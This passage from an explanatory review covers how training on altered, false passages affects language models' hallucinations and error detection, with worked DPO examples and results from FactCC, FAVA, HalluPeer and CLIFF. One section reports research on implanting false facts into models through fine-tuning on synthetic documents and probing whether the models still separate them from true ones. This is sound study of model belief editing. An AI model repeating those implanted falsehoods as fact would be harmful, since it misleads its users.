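Here $\mathbb E$ is the average over all pairs, $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference model. The two models are identical at the start, so the margin $m$ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. The margin grows if the model learns to favour the correct passage more than the reference model does.

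The log-probability of a passage is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the margin is also a sum over tokens. For example, the prompt might be "What happened to Steve Jobs at Apple?", the chosen answer "Jobs left Apple in 1985 and founded NeXT", and the rejected answer the same sentence with 1988 in place of 1985. The numbers below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

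| Tokens | Reference, 1985 version | Reference, 1988 version | Trained, 1985 version | Trained, 1988 version | Contribution to $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs left Apple in | −9.0 | −9.0 | −9.4 | −9.4 | 0 |
| 1985 / 1988 | −1.5 | −2.5 | −1.2 | −3.4 | 1.2 |
| and | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.1 | 0.1 |
| founded | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.1 |
| NeXT | −0.4 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| Total | −13.9 | −15.4 | −14.0 | −17.1 | 1.6 |

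The first four words contribute nothing because they and their context are the same in both versions, so any model gives them the same probabilities, which cancel in the subtraction. The year contributes most. The last three words are also the same in both versions, but they follow different years, so their probabilities can differ. A model that has learned that NeXT dates from 1985 should give "NeXT" a slightly lower probability after "1988".

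With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.6 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.62. But the log-probability of the whole correct sentence has fallen slightly, from −13.9 to −14.0, because its opening lost 0.4. The loss depends only on the difference between the two versions, so it doesn't prevent this. DPO can therefore make 1985 more likely relative to 1988 while making both sentences less likely.

### One changed word in a long paragraph

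If the wrong year is at token 150 of a 300-token paragraph, the 149 tokens before it are the same in both versions and cancel, so their style and subject matter have no effect on the training. This is the main appeal of a minimal edit. But the program has to process 600 tokens to get a signal about one fact, and a longer opening adds computation without adding signal.

The 150 tokens after the year don't cancel exactly. Each may contribute very little, especially once the paragraph has moved on from Jobs, but at 0.01 each they would add 1.5 to the margin, more than the 1.2 from the year. The model could then reduce the loss largely by giving less probability to the text after a wrong year, which wouldn't necessarily stop it from writing the wrong year. An earlier edit changes the context of more tokens, while an edit to the last word avoids this problem because nothing follows it.

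If a language model rephrases the altered passage throughout, the two passages' contributions to the margin cancel exactly only up to the first word that differs. Suppose the chosen and rejected passages each have 100 tokens, and a preference for the chosen style adds 0.05 per token. Style then adds 5 to the margin, about four times as much as the year adds. Style-debiased versions of DPO aim to remove this contribution. Without that correction, learning the style also weakens training on the fact, because the gradient from each pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which shrinks as the margin $m$ grows.

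*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* changes the margin to keep that push strong. Its method replaces $m$ with

$$m - \lambda\,\Delta h,$$

where $\Delta h$ is 1 if the chosen answer is factual and the rejected one is not, and 0 if both have the same label. In the Jobs example, with $\beta$ still at 0.1, the push has a weight of 0.46 under ordinary DPO. With $\lambda = 100$, the value in the paper's main experiments, the weight is almost 1, and it stays high until the margin approaches 100. The change applies to the whole margin, however, so it strengthens whatever distinguishes the two texts, including style.

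The method also swaps the chosen and rejected answers when annotators preferred the false one. An annotator might favour "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" over a plain "Canberra", and ordinary DPO would then train the model to repeat the error. Altered passages are already labelled, so they shouldn't need this swap.

### Why not just train on the false passages?

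Ordinary training on text raises the probability of every passage in the training set. The loss has no term for whether a passage is true, so adding the 1988 sentence to the data makes the model more likely to produce 1988. A warning before the sentence would give the model a way to distinguish it, but the loss would still train the model to produce the sentence after the warning.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models on false facts to find out whether developers could control what a model treats as true. Their 24 facts ranged from the obviously false (gravity follows an inverse cube law) to the conceivable (the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to LIV Golf in 2022). For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, and a language model then generated news articles, textbooks, academic papers and other documents set in that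 world. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, usually on one fact at a time, using 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They also put a tag in front of each false document. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to bring up the false fact in unrelated answers.

One false fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the trained model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, and a second model judged whether the answers fitted the false temperature or the true one. They also told the trained model that its training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, and had another model argue with it over four turns. In these tests, the trained models' answers still fitted most of the false facts, but not some of the most absurd. The model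 trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false and 20 true facts and examined its internal activations. A probe (a simple classifier that reads these activations) could still distinguish most of the false facts from true statements. It missed every invented event dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated shortly before. Even its successes may reflect wording rather than falsehood. They found that the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and they suspect that the probe used this difference.

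An altered passage would normally expose a model to a false fact far less than 40,000 documents do. Slocum and colleagues also found that varied documents worked better than paraphrases of one description. But people who alter passages try to make them plausible, and plausible falsehoods were the easiest to implant.

Training on false text might also do broader damage. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a post describing a series of small experiments, tested this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. The false documents concerned wrong baking instructions, an invented dwarf planet, or mathematical results that depend on where one is. The experiment then used a probe to score 40 simple statements, such as "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games", as probably true or probably false. Three sets of ordinary text served as controls.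 For the 8-billion-parameter model, the average scores were:

| Training data | Examples | True statements | False statements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| False: baking | 40,000 | 0.83 | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| False: dwarf planet | 60,000 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| False: mathematics | 80,000 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Control: travel bookings | 80,000 | 0.91 | 0.04 | 0.88 |
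| Control: assistant conversations | 80,000 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 |
| Control: real mathematics problems | 80,000 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

All three false sets narrowed the gap, mainly because true statements scored lower. Refitting the probe after training didn't remove the effect. The post concludes that false facts specifically make true and false statements harder to separate, but the mathematics control makes this doubtful. Training on real mathematics problems narrowed the gap by 0.13, more than the false baking documents did and nearly as much as the 0.15 average for the three false sets. The gap also narrowed more as the number of false documents grew, so it is hard to separate the effect of a fact's subject from the effect of the amount of training. Synthetic documents about true facts would have been a better control.

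Training on true text can also make a model less accurate. In *Alleviating Hallucinations of Large Language Models through Induced Hallucinations*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the chat model Llama 2 7B on 3,500 accurate biographies from Wikipedia. The share of correct facts in the biographies it wrote, measured with the FActScore benchmark, fell from 63.8% to 28.7%. The share of requests it answered rose from 37.5% to 99.5%. Zhang and colleagues think it had learned to answer whether or not it had information about the person.

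### Subtracting a model trained to be wrong

The same paper by Zhang and colleagues also makes use of the harm that false text does. They had ChatGPT turn true statements into false ones, for example by moving a conference from Bangkok to Singapore, and trained a second model to produce such errors. The original model keeps its parameters. At each step of writing, a program scores every possible next token $x_t$ with both models:

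$$F_t = \beta\log p_{\text{original}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \log p_{\text{wrong}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

It then converts the scores to probabilities. This $\beta$ sets the weight of the original model and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO.

In another invented example, the original model gives 1988 a probability of 0.40 and 1985 a probability of 0.35, so on its own it would choose the wrong year. The wrong model gives them 0.50 and 0.10. With $\beta = 1$, 1988 scores −0.22 and 1985 scores 1.25, so the correct year is selected. The subtraction can also give nonsense a high score. If the original model gives "teapot" a probability of 0.0001 and the wrong model gives it 0.000001, "teapot" scores 4.6, higher than either year. Zhang and colleagues therefore discard any token that scores too far below the original model's most probable token before they subtract.

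TruthfulQA contains 817 questions about common misconceptions. The score used here is the share of questions on which a model gives the best answer a higher probability than every false one. Subtracting the predictions of a model trained on 10,000 false answers raised Llama 2 7B's score from 37.6% to 46.3%. In generated biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 63.8% to 66.3%. For example, the method corrected the birth year of the Soviet general Vasily Chuikov from 1904 to 1900. With the subtraction reversed, the model wrote that Chuikov graduated from the University of Chuikov in 2031. Using two models made generation about 1.6 times slower.

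The false answers may account for only about half of the TruthfulQA result. Llama 2 comes in a base version and a chat version with further training, and simply subtracting the base version from the chat version gave 41.8%. The wrong model seems to have started from the base version, so subtracting it probably also includes the difference between the base and chat versions.

Later tests found smaller benefits. Jin and colleagues, who worked at the same company as several of Zhang's co-authors, tried the method with Llama 2 and Mistral models on two sets of open-ended factual questions. It changed the share of correct answers by between −0.7 and +2.4 percentage points compared with always choosing the most probable token. In *DHI*, Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the method's score on the TruthfulQA measure as 40.5%, not the original 46.3%. They do not explain the difference, although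 their figures for two related measures nearly match the original ones.

Guo and colleagues argue that a model trained on a few kinds of error learns to make only those kinds, so subtracting that model does little to reduce other kinds. They train their wrong model without altered passages, using data that contains correct answers. In the printed formula, the loss gives the crucial tokens a small fraction of their normal weight, although the text describes a negative weight. Their method scored 41.9%, a modest improvement on 40.5%, and they tested it only on Llama 2.

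*HICD* (2025) induces errors by spreading out the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. Its formula ranks tokens the same way as Zhang's, with $\beta = (1+\alpha)/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the contrast strength.

Work on models that describe images gives a reason to doubt that such subtractions remove hallucinations at all. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, studied three related methods, which confuse the model with a noisy image, a misleading instruction or poorly chosen parts of the image. Most of the improvement in captions came from the rule that discards improbable tokens, which makes random sampling behave more like always choosing the most probable token. Replacing the subtraction with random noise worked at least as well.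 The discarding rule can't explain Zhang's gains, because their baseline already chose the most probable token. Noise seems unlikely to explain them either, since the results depended heavily on which model they subtracted, but the same noise test would be worth running on their method.

Zhang and colleagues also compared inserted errors with natural ones. They had Llama 2 answer 1,000 questions based on Wikipedia articles, then trained a wrong model on the 294 answers that human experts judged to be hallucinated. Subtracting this model gave 39.2% on TruthfulQA, and subtracting one trained on 1,000 of ChatGPT's false answers gave 39.1%. Natural errors therefore seem to have been more useful per example. But subtracting the untouched base model gave 41.8%, and only the set of 10,000 inserted errors did better than that.

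## Does practice on inserted errors help a model find and fix real ones?

Practice on inserted errors usually helps a model find and fix real ones, but by much less than scores on inserted errors suggest. Checkers trained on altered passages often label 90% or more of new altered passages correctly, provided the same procedure made both sets. On real errors, their scores range from chance to almost 90%.

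Most of the scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of a checker's accuracy on correct texts and its accuracy on wrong ones. Natural errors can be rare, so a checker that never reports any could still have high ordinary accuracy. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%.

### FactCC on real summaries

Kryściński and colleagues tested FactCC on 503 sentences that ten summarisation systems had written and the researchers had labelled by hand, so every error in the test was natural. FactCC scored 74.15%. The same starting model, BERT, scored 52.07% when trained on FEVER, a dataset of claims written by people, and 51.51% when trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for whether one follows from the other. Training on crude errors inserted into news articles therefore worked better for checking news summaries than training on human-written examples about other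 subjects. Kryściński and colleagues attribute this to the difference in subject matter, and to summarisation systems making kinds of error that people writing false claims don't.

Another test used pairs of summary sentences, one right and one wrong. FactCC picked the right one in 70.0% of pairs, compared with 67.6% for the best earlier model.

Natural errors did play a small part in building FactCC. Kryściński and colleagues trained it for ten passes through the data and chose which saved version to keep by its score on another 931 hand-labelled summary sentences, which FactCC never trained on.

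Crowdworkers checked 100 summary sentences with and without highlights from a version of FactCC that marks suspect words. The highlights cut the average time per sentence from 225 seconds to 178 and raised the coefficient of agreement between workers from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still poor. More agreement doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, since highlights could also steer everyone towards the same wrong answer.

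### A checker that took synonyms for errors

In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, Goyal and Durrett (2020) built a checker that tests whether the source supports each grammatical link in a sentence. In "Jobs left Apple in 1988", for example, one link joins "left" to its subject "Jobs" and another joins "left" to "1988".

The researchers compared several kinds of training data. In one, a program swapped words of the same part of speech, such as two nouns. In another, a paraphrasing model wrote ten versions of a sentence, and a program labelled new links in the lowest-ranked versions as errors. The paraphrasing errors are natural, but the program's labels are guesses, which agreed with the researchers' own labels 82% of the time on 100 sentence pairs.

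Goyal and Durrett then tested each checker on four kinds of text. The scores are the percentage of links labelled correctly:

| Training data | Word swaps | Paraphrases | Correct synonyms | Unsupported additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 98.5 | 71.6 | 29.6 | 80.0 |
| Paraphrases | 90.2 | 88.4 | 82.9 | 74.8 |
| Paraphrases and synonyms | 90.5 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 73.9 |
| Paraphrases, synonyms and additions | 92.4 | 87.8 | 96.9 | 97.6 |

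The checker trained on word swaps wrongly flagged about 70% of the links in the synonym test, where every link is labelled correct. On paraphrases it scored 71.6%, slightly below the 72.7% it would have scored by calling every link correct.

The way the program labels word swaps probably explains this. It marks a link as correct if the same link is in the source and as wrong if the link is new. A checker can therefore get every training label right by looking for the same words in the source, without learning that two different words can mean the same thing. (FactCC's back-translated sentences were meant to block this shortcut.)

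The lower rows show that practice helped mainly with the kind of example added to the training data. Adding synonyms raised the synonym score by 13 points, and adding unsupported details raised the unsupported-detail score by almost 24. The other scores hardly changed.

On the same sentence pairs that Kryściński and colleagues used for ranking, the checker trained on paraphrases and synonyms preferred the right sentence 83.6% of the time, compared with 70.0% for FactCC and 83.9% for people in an earlier study. The starting model could account for most of the difference between the two checkers, because Goyal and Durrett started from ELECTRA, a stronger model than FactCC's BERT. After training only on MNLI, ELECTRA scored 82.0% and BERT scored 72.3%.

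Labelling individual links did help. When Goyal and Durrett trained ELECTRA on the paraphrase data, it scored 83.6% with link labels and 73.9% with one label per sentence. The sentence labels separated reference paraphrases from the paraphrasing model's poor ones, so a checker could learn to recognise clumsy writing without finding the error.

### From 96% to chance

The same researchers measured the gap between inserted and natural errors directly a year later. Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, trained checkers on two kinds of artificial data: errors made by FactCC's rules, and low-ranked paraphrases like those in their earlier study. They did this separately for CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Then they tested each checker on new examples from the same procedure and on real summaries that people had labelled. These are the balanced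 accuracies for the real summaries, next to the scores on held-out artificial examples:

| News collection | Training data | What the checker judges | Held-out artificial examples | Real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | FactCC's rules | Whole sentence | 96.4% | 72.3% |
| CNN/DailyMail | FactCC's rules | Each link | 95.4% | 76.7% |
| CNN/DailyMail | Poor paraphrases | Whole sentence | 91.2% | 64.4% |
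| CNN/DailyMail | Poor paraphrases | Each link | 97.3% | 72.1% |
| XSum | FactCC's rules | Whole sentence | 96.1% | 50.9% |
| XSum | FactCC's rules | Each link | 94.3% | 51.2% |
| XSum | Poor paraphrases | Whole sentence | 97.9% | 54.2% |
| XSum | Poor paraphrases | Each link | 97.1% | 53.0% |

On real summaries, the checkers' scores fell by 19 to 27 points for CNN/DailyMail and by more than 40 for XSum, where they ended up close to guessing. No one could have predicted the larger drop from the held-out scores, which were just as high for XSum as for CNN/DailyMail.

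Summaries from the two collections contain different kinds of errors. Only 14% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Goyal and Durrett examined contained an error, usually because a system had compressed or merged sentences badly. In one summary, two boys from Delaware were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. On XSum, 60% of the errors by the summarisation model BART added information that was not in the article. FactCC's rules give a checker little practice with such additions.

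Mislabeled training examples may have made the XSum results worse. The reference summaries are labeled correct in the artificial data, but Maynez and colleagues had found unsupported content in about three quarters of XSum's references. A checker trained on them learns to accept the kind of unsupported content it later has to catch.

Goyal and Durrett also plotted accuracy on CNN/DailyMail during training. It rose steadily on held-out artificial examples but jumped up and down on real summaries from one saved version to the next, especially for the checker trained on FactCC's rules. They picked versions using hand-labelled summaries, as Kryściński and colleagues had. Someone with only inserted errors would have had no good way to choose a version, and might have ended up with accuracy well below 76.7%.

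The 2020 study had found a similar pattern for the model trained on MNLI. Its accuracy on MNLI rose steadily, while its ability to rank summaries fluctuated. At its best, it ranked summaries better than the link checker ever did, but its MNLI accuracy did not show when it had reached that point.

Natural errors made better training data for XSum. The link checker scored 78.7% after training on 2,000 hand-labelled summaries, compared with 51–53% after training on at least 40,000 artificial examples. But the same checker scored 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, below the 76.7% achieved there with FactCC's rules. The kind of error mattered more than whether it occurred naturally.

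Within XSum, link checkers did about as well on summarisation systems they had not been trained on. Goyal and Durrett tested them on four systems whose summaries were left out of the training data, and they scored between 74.1% and 85.3%. When the training data included some of each system's own summaries, they scored between 75.8% and 84.5%.

### Errors inserted by a language model

FAVA's makers used language models to insert errors of six types, but they tested it on natural ones. Mishra and colleagues had 902 passages by ChatGPT and Llama 2 in which people had marked the errors. FAVA, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, received each passage with five documents retrieved from Wikipedia. The scores below are F1 scores out of 100 for deciding whether a sentence contains any error:

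| Checker | ChatGPT's text | Llama 2 70B's text |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50.1 | 68.4 |
| ChatGPT with retrieved documents | 64.8 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4 | 60.8 | 74.2 |
| FActScore | 67.7 | 71.2 |
| FAVA | 79.6 | 80.3 |

This is good evidence of transfer, though the comparison with GPT-4 is uneven. Mishra and colleagues gave GPT-4 no retrieved documents because of the cost, and documents had helped ChatGPT a lot. They also report no scores on held-out inserted errors, so readers can't tell how much FAVA's performance dropped on natural ones.

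FAVA had more trouble naming the type of error, with average F1 scores of 48.1 on ChatGPT's text and 47.2 on Llama's. Relation errors, such as saying that Messi acquired a football club, were the only type on which some model without this training beat it on both sets of text. On Llama's text, GPT-4 scored 60.0 for these errors and FAVA scored 34.5. Relation errors are rare in real text, but FAVA's practice errors were spread almost evenly over the six types, so it may have learned to expect relation errors too often. Their rarity also means that these scores are based on few cases.

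To test editing, Mishra and colleagues had FAVA correct biographies by three models. FActScore then estimated the percentage of facts that Wikipedia supports:

| Author of the biographies | Unedited | Edited by FAVA | Edited by ChatGPT with documents | Edited by a larger Llama 2 with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.7 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 58.7 |
| Alpaca 13B | 42.5 | 51.8 | 43.9 | 48.6 |
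| Alpaca 7B | 38.8 | 43.2 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

FAVA improved all three sets of biographies, while the larger Llama 2 model made two of them worse. So giving a Llama model documents and asking it to edit doesn't fully explain FAVA's improvement. But deleting a doubtful sentence can raise the percentage of supported facts, as correcting one can, and FAVA deletes some kinds of error rather than replacing them. Even in FAVA's best result, almost half the facts in Alpaca 13B's biographies remained unsupported.

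FAVA's gains also depended on the documents it was given. In a separate test on Alpaca 13B's biographies, it raised the score by 1.7 points with one retrieved document and by 4.5 with five. The gain was 7.6 points when one of the five was the introductory paragraph about the person.

Mishra and colleagues also had human judges check 50 outputs each from FAVA and ChatGPT with retrieval against the retrieved documents. FAVA flagged more errors per passage (2.4 against 1.9), and the judges found its detections and edits correct more often.

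Chen and colleagues reported a similar success with their editor PURR, which they trained on text that GPT-3.5 had corrupted. PURR made model-written answers more consistent with retrieved evidence than earlier editors did, and it ran much faster.

The models that FAVA beat date from 2023, so its results don't show whether a specially trained checker still has an advantage over a newer general-purpose model. Peer reviews provide a recent test of this.

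### Inserted errors in the test as well

Some of the later results are weak evidence about natural errors because a language model also wrote the false texts in the test. Scirè and colleagues report that on one such benchmark, their LLM-Oasis, GPT-4o was only about 60% accurate at telling true texts from false ones. People checked the test items, and the result shows that GPT-4's subtle alterations are hard to spot. But it doesn't show how well a checker trained on such alterations would find the mistakes GPT-4 makes without being asked to.

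*Teaching with Lies* (2025) tested whether the order of training examples matters. It used preference training to build checkers, with false answers as the rejected texts, and presented the same examples either in random order or from easy to hard. On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, the easy-to-hard order raised the F1 score of a model with 1 billion parameters from 0.528 to 0.664. But MedHallu's false answers are also machine-made, so the checker could have become better at recognising errors that language models write on request.

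### Twenty real mistakes in peer reviews

In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested the same checkers on inserted and natural errors in peer reviews of papers submitted to a conference. A statement in a review counts as a hallucination if the submitted paper contradicts it or doesn't support it, so the benchmark measures consistency with the source.

The researchers collected 38,063 reviews of 12,000 papers from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS. The language model Qwen3-32B rewrote sentences in these reviews to insert 205 types of error, such as a wrong citation year or an exaggerated comparison. It then discarded any rewrite that kept the original meaning. This filter cannot guarantee an error, because a rewritten sentence can have a different meaning and still be true of the paper.

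Four older, general-purpose checkers scored only 51–52% at telling altered NeurIPS reviews from originals, and the best language model not trained for the task scored 63%. Qwen3-32B scored 90% after training on altered NeurIPS reviews. It also scored 91% on ICLR reviews, so it had not just learned patterns specific to NeurIPS reviews.

Next, Lin and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-32B had learned to recognise its own style of error. They had two other models, Mistral-Small-3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, insert new errors into the test reviews. The F1 scores for detecting an altered review barely changed:

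| Conference | Errors by Qwen3-32B | Errors by Mistral | Errors by Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 89.8 | 87.8 | 91.7 |
| ICLR | 89.1 | 87.9 | 89.2 |

Performance at marking the exact words at fault fell slightly more, by 4.5 points in the worst case. Lin and colleagues conclude that the checker detects real inconsistencies rather than superficial traces. The test makes it unlikely that the checker relies on quirks peculiar to Qwen, but it can't rule out traces that all three models share. The models followed the same instructions and rewrote sentences written by human reviewers, so any general difference between machine and human prose would still reveal which sentence was altered. Lin and colleagues also cut training inputs off at 4,096 tokens, less than the length of a typical conference paper, and report no test in which the checker is given the review without the paper.

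The stronger test used natural errors. Two experts compared 1,161 real NeurIPS reviews with the papers, without seeing any checker's output, and found 20 reviews with a hallucination. Lin and colleagues then ran checkers that had trained only on altered ICLR reviews. The last two columns below follow from their counts:

| Checker | Accuracy on altered NeurIPS reviews | Real errors found, of 20 | False alarms, of 1,141 | Precision | Balanced accuracy on real reviews |
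|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 63% | 19 | 337 | 5.3% | 83% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 86% | 20 | 252 | 7.4% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | not given | 14 | 388 | 3.5% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 88% | 16 | 264 | 5.7% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 56% | 20 | 376 | 5.1% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, untrained | not given | 17 | 3 | 85% | 92% |

The trained Qwen3-32B found all 20 errors, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. Precision is the share of flagged reviews that really contain an error. If $\pi$ is the share of all reviews with an error, $r$ the share of those that the checker flags, and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

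$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Here $\pi = 20/1161$, $r = 1$ and $f = 0.221$, which gives a precision of about 7%. An editor would have to read 272 flagged reviews to find the 20 with errors. If half of all reviews contained an error, as in the artificial test, the same checker would have a precision of 82%. Precision therefore falls mostly because real errors are rare.

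Lin and colleagues also found a similar figure when they ran a trained checker on 13,803 NeurIPS reviews and examined 200 of the cases it flagged. Experts confirmed 11 of the 200, or 5.5%.

Some false alarms occurred on sentences where reviewers had repeated an exaggerated claim from the paper itself. These sentences agree with their source, so a checker that compared the two carefully should not flag them. We would expect these false alarms if the checker had partly learned what inserted exaggerations sound like.

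Finding all 20 errors rules out chance, since a checker that flagged 22% of reviews at random would catch about four. But 20 cases are too few to establish that the checker finds every real error, because a checker with a true detection rate of only 83% would still find all 20 about one time in forty. The result also doesn't show that training improved detection, since the untrained Qwen3-32B had already found 19. The three-error gap with Claude Opus 4.7 could also be luck. And a flagged review seems to count as a success whichever sentence caused the flag, so the checker may have flagged a review for the wrong reason.

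The false alarms are better evidence because they come from over a thousand correct reviews. Training Qwen3-32B cut them from 337 to 252, a real but modest gain, while Claude Opus 4.7 raised three without any special training. Lin and colleagues suggest using the trained checker as a first filter and passing what it flags to a person or a stronger model. That makes sense if the trained checker is much cheaper to run and missing an error matters a lot. Otherwise, the stronger model on its own looks better on these numbers.

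Training helped much less on natural errors than on inserted ones. It raised Qwen3-32B's balanced accuracy by 23 points on altered reviews, but by only 6 on real ones. The test on altered reviews also ranked the trained models wrongly. The smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored slightly higher than Qwen3-32B on that test, but missed four real errors that Qwen3-32B caught.

The real errors may have been easier to find than the inserted ones. Before training, Qwen3-32B found 61% of the altered reviews but 95% of the real reviews with errors. Experts comparing a review with a long technical paper probably notice the most obvious mistakes first, and any subtle ones that they missed but the model caught would appear in the table as false alarms.

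### Why the studies disagree

Whether practice helps seems to depend mostly on the kind of error. Training on errors inserted by FactCC's rules helped a checker on CNN/DailyMail, where systems mix up details from the article, but barely helped on XSum, where they add new ones. The 11 confirmed mistakes in peer reviews include several that a program could easily have inserted. One reviewer wrote that a paper used the model Phi-3 when it used Phi-2, and another wrote "minimizes" where the paper maximizes. Practice on small edits should help with mistakes like these, but a checker trained on small editsselected the examples, so they may overrepresent such mistakes.

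The choice of model for inserting errors seems to matter less. In HalluPeer, replacing Qwen with Mistral or Llama barely affected the scores with the same instructions. On XSum, replacing FactCC's rules with a paraphrasing model was a complete change of method, but the checkers still scored near chance. None of these studies varied the inserting model during training and then tested on natural errors, which would be more informative.

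How much this training helps depends on how good the base model already is. Training on altered reviews raised balanced accuracy on real reviews by 10 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6 for Qwen3-32B, but the trained 7B model still did worse than the 32B model did without the training. FAVA's large lead in 2024 was over models that were poor at this task. Altered passages may still be a cheap way to improve a small checker, but the case for using them on the strongest models is weaker.

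Finally, nearly all the successful checkers could compare the text with a news article, a submitted paper or pages from Wikipedia. A model can learn to make such comparisons even for facts it has never seen, but without a source it is limited to what it already knows.

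## Do models trained this way write fewer falsehoods?

Models trained on pairs of passages usually write fewer falsehoods when the test resembles the training. For pairs made by inserting errors, the evidence mostly concerns whether summaries, or answers drawn from supplied documents, agree with their sources. The best evidence for factual accuracy comes from pairs that the model wrote itself and an automatic fact-checker ranked. On unfamiliar tasks the gains often shrink, and some models get worse.

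It is harder to score a model on the text it writes than on how well it spots errors in a given text. Each model writes a different text, so researchers have to check every one for errors, and most use another language model to do it. A model can also make fewer errors by making fewer claims, so the number of true claims that remain matters too.

### Summaries

Cao and Wang tested CLIFF on BART and PEGASUS. They measured source consistency with QuestEval, a program that writes questions about a summary and its article, then tries to answer each text's questions from the other text. These are its scores, out of 100:

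| Model and news collection | Ordinary training | CLIFF, six sets of inserted errors | CLIFF, the model's own doubtful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, XSum | 33.09 | 33.15–33.35 | 33.35 |
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 50.94 | 50.96–51.05 | 51.05 |
| PEGASUS, XSum | 32.50 | 32.96–33.16 | 33.21 |
| PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | 50.21 | 50.99–51.17 | 50.85 |

The improvements are all under one point. With BART, only three of the eight versions of CLIFF beat ordinary training by a statistically significant margin on XSum, and none did on CNN/DailyMail. QuestEval is also a rough measure. In a set of summaries checked by people, its scores had a correlation of only −0.43 with the share of text marked as wrong on XSum, and −0.33 on CNN/DailyMail.

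Inserted errors and the model's own errors gave similar results. But the sets differed in size, and nobody confirmed that the model's own summaries were wrong. None of the studies described here compares the two kinds of error under equal conditions. The two may also complement each other, since adding swapped names to the model's own summaries raised BART's score on CNN/DailyMail to 51.32.

Human judges saw clearer differences. Three people compared summaries of 100 articles from each collection with those of the ordinary BART model, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated most summaries as equally factual. The table shows how often they found a summary better or worse than the ordinary one:

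| Method | Factual consistency, XSum | Factual consistency, CNN/DailyMail | Informativeness, XSum | Informativeness, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new training; FactCC picks among candidates | 23.7% better, 4.7% worse | 4.7% better, 0.7% worse | 3.3% better, 12.3% worse | 2.3% better, 11.3% worse |
| Direct penalty on inserted errors (masked names) | 26.3% better, 11.7% worse | 17.3% better, 3.0% worse | 6.3% better, 13.0% worse | 18.0% better, 11.0% worse |
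| CLIFF, with summaries of other articles as the wrong texts | 21.7% better, 10.3% worse | 20.7% better, 2.3% worse | 5.3% better, 14.7% worse | 17.3% better, 8.0% worse |
| CLIFF, with the model's own doubtful summaries | 31.3% better, 7.0% worse | 20.0% better, 2.3% worse | 8.7% better, 13.0% worse | 15.7% better, 8.7% worse |

The third row is a control, because its wrong texts are correct summaries of unrelated articles. On CNN/DailyMail, using these worked as well as using the model's own doubtful summaries, so learning to tell a right detail from a wrong one can't explain the whole improvement there. On XSum, the model's own doubtful summaries worked better.

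The judges saw no summaries from a version of CLIFF trained on inserted errors. Their ratings cover inserted errors only in the second row, where training directly lowered the probability of summaries with a wrong name. That method is riskier, since BART's QuestEval score on CNN/DailyMail fell from 50.94 to 49.77 when Cao and Wang used it with swapped names instead.

Every method made summaries of XSum articles somewhat less informative, while the three training methods made CNN/DailyMail summaries more informative. However, the judges' agreement on informativeness was low, with a coefficient of about 0.33 on both collections.

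Galeshchuk, who used DPO to stop the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 from embellishing Ukrainian news summaries, also measured whether the summaries were consistent with their source articles. GPT-4 judged summaries of 3,000 new articles and found no hallucination in 72.1% of them before DPO and 81.5% after. GPT-4 had also written the embellishments for the training data, and its instructions for judging were confusing because it had to verify that the summary was "not consistent" with the article, but answer "Yes" if it was consistent.

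Human annotators checked 50 summaries from each model and found added details in 11 from the model before DPO and 6 from the model after it. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Overlap with the reference summaries, measured by ROUGE-L, rose from 23.4 to 29.7. Dropping a few added words from a minority of summaries would explain only a little of that increase, so the model probably also learned to imitate the references in other ways. Repeating the training with Llama's unembellished summaries as the rejected texts would show how much the added details mattered. Galeshchuk does not report whether the summaries became shorter.

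### A true and a false document side by side

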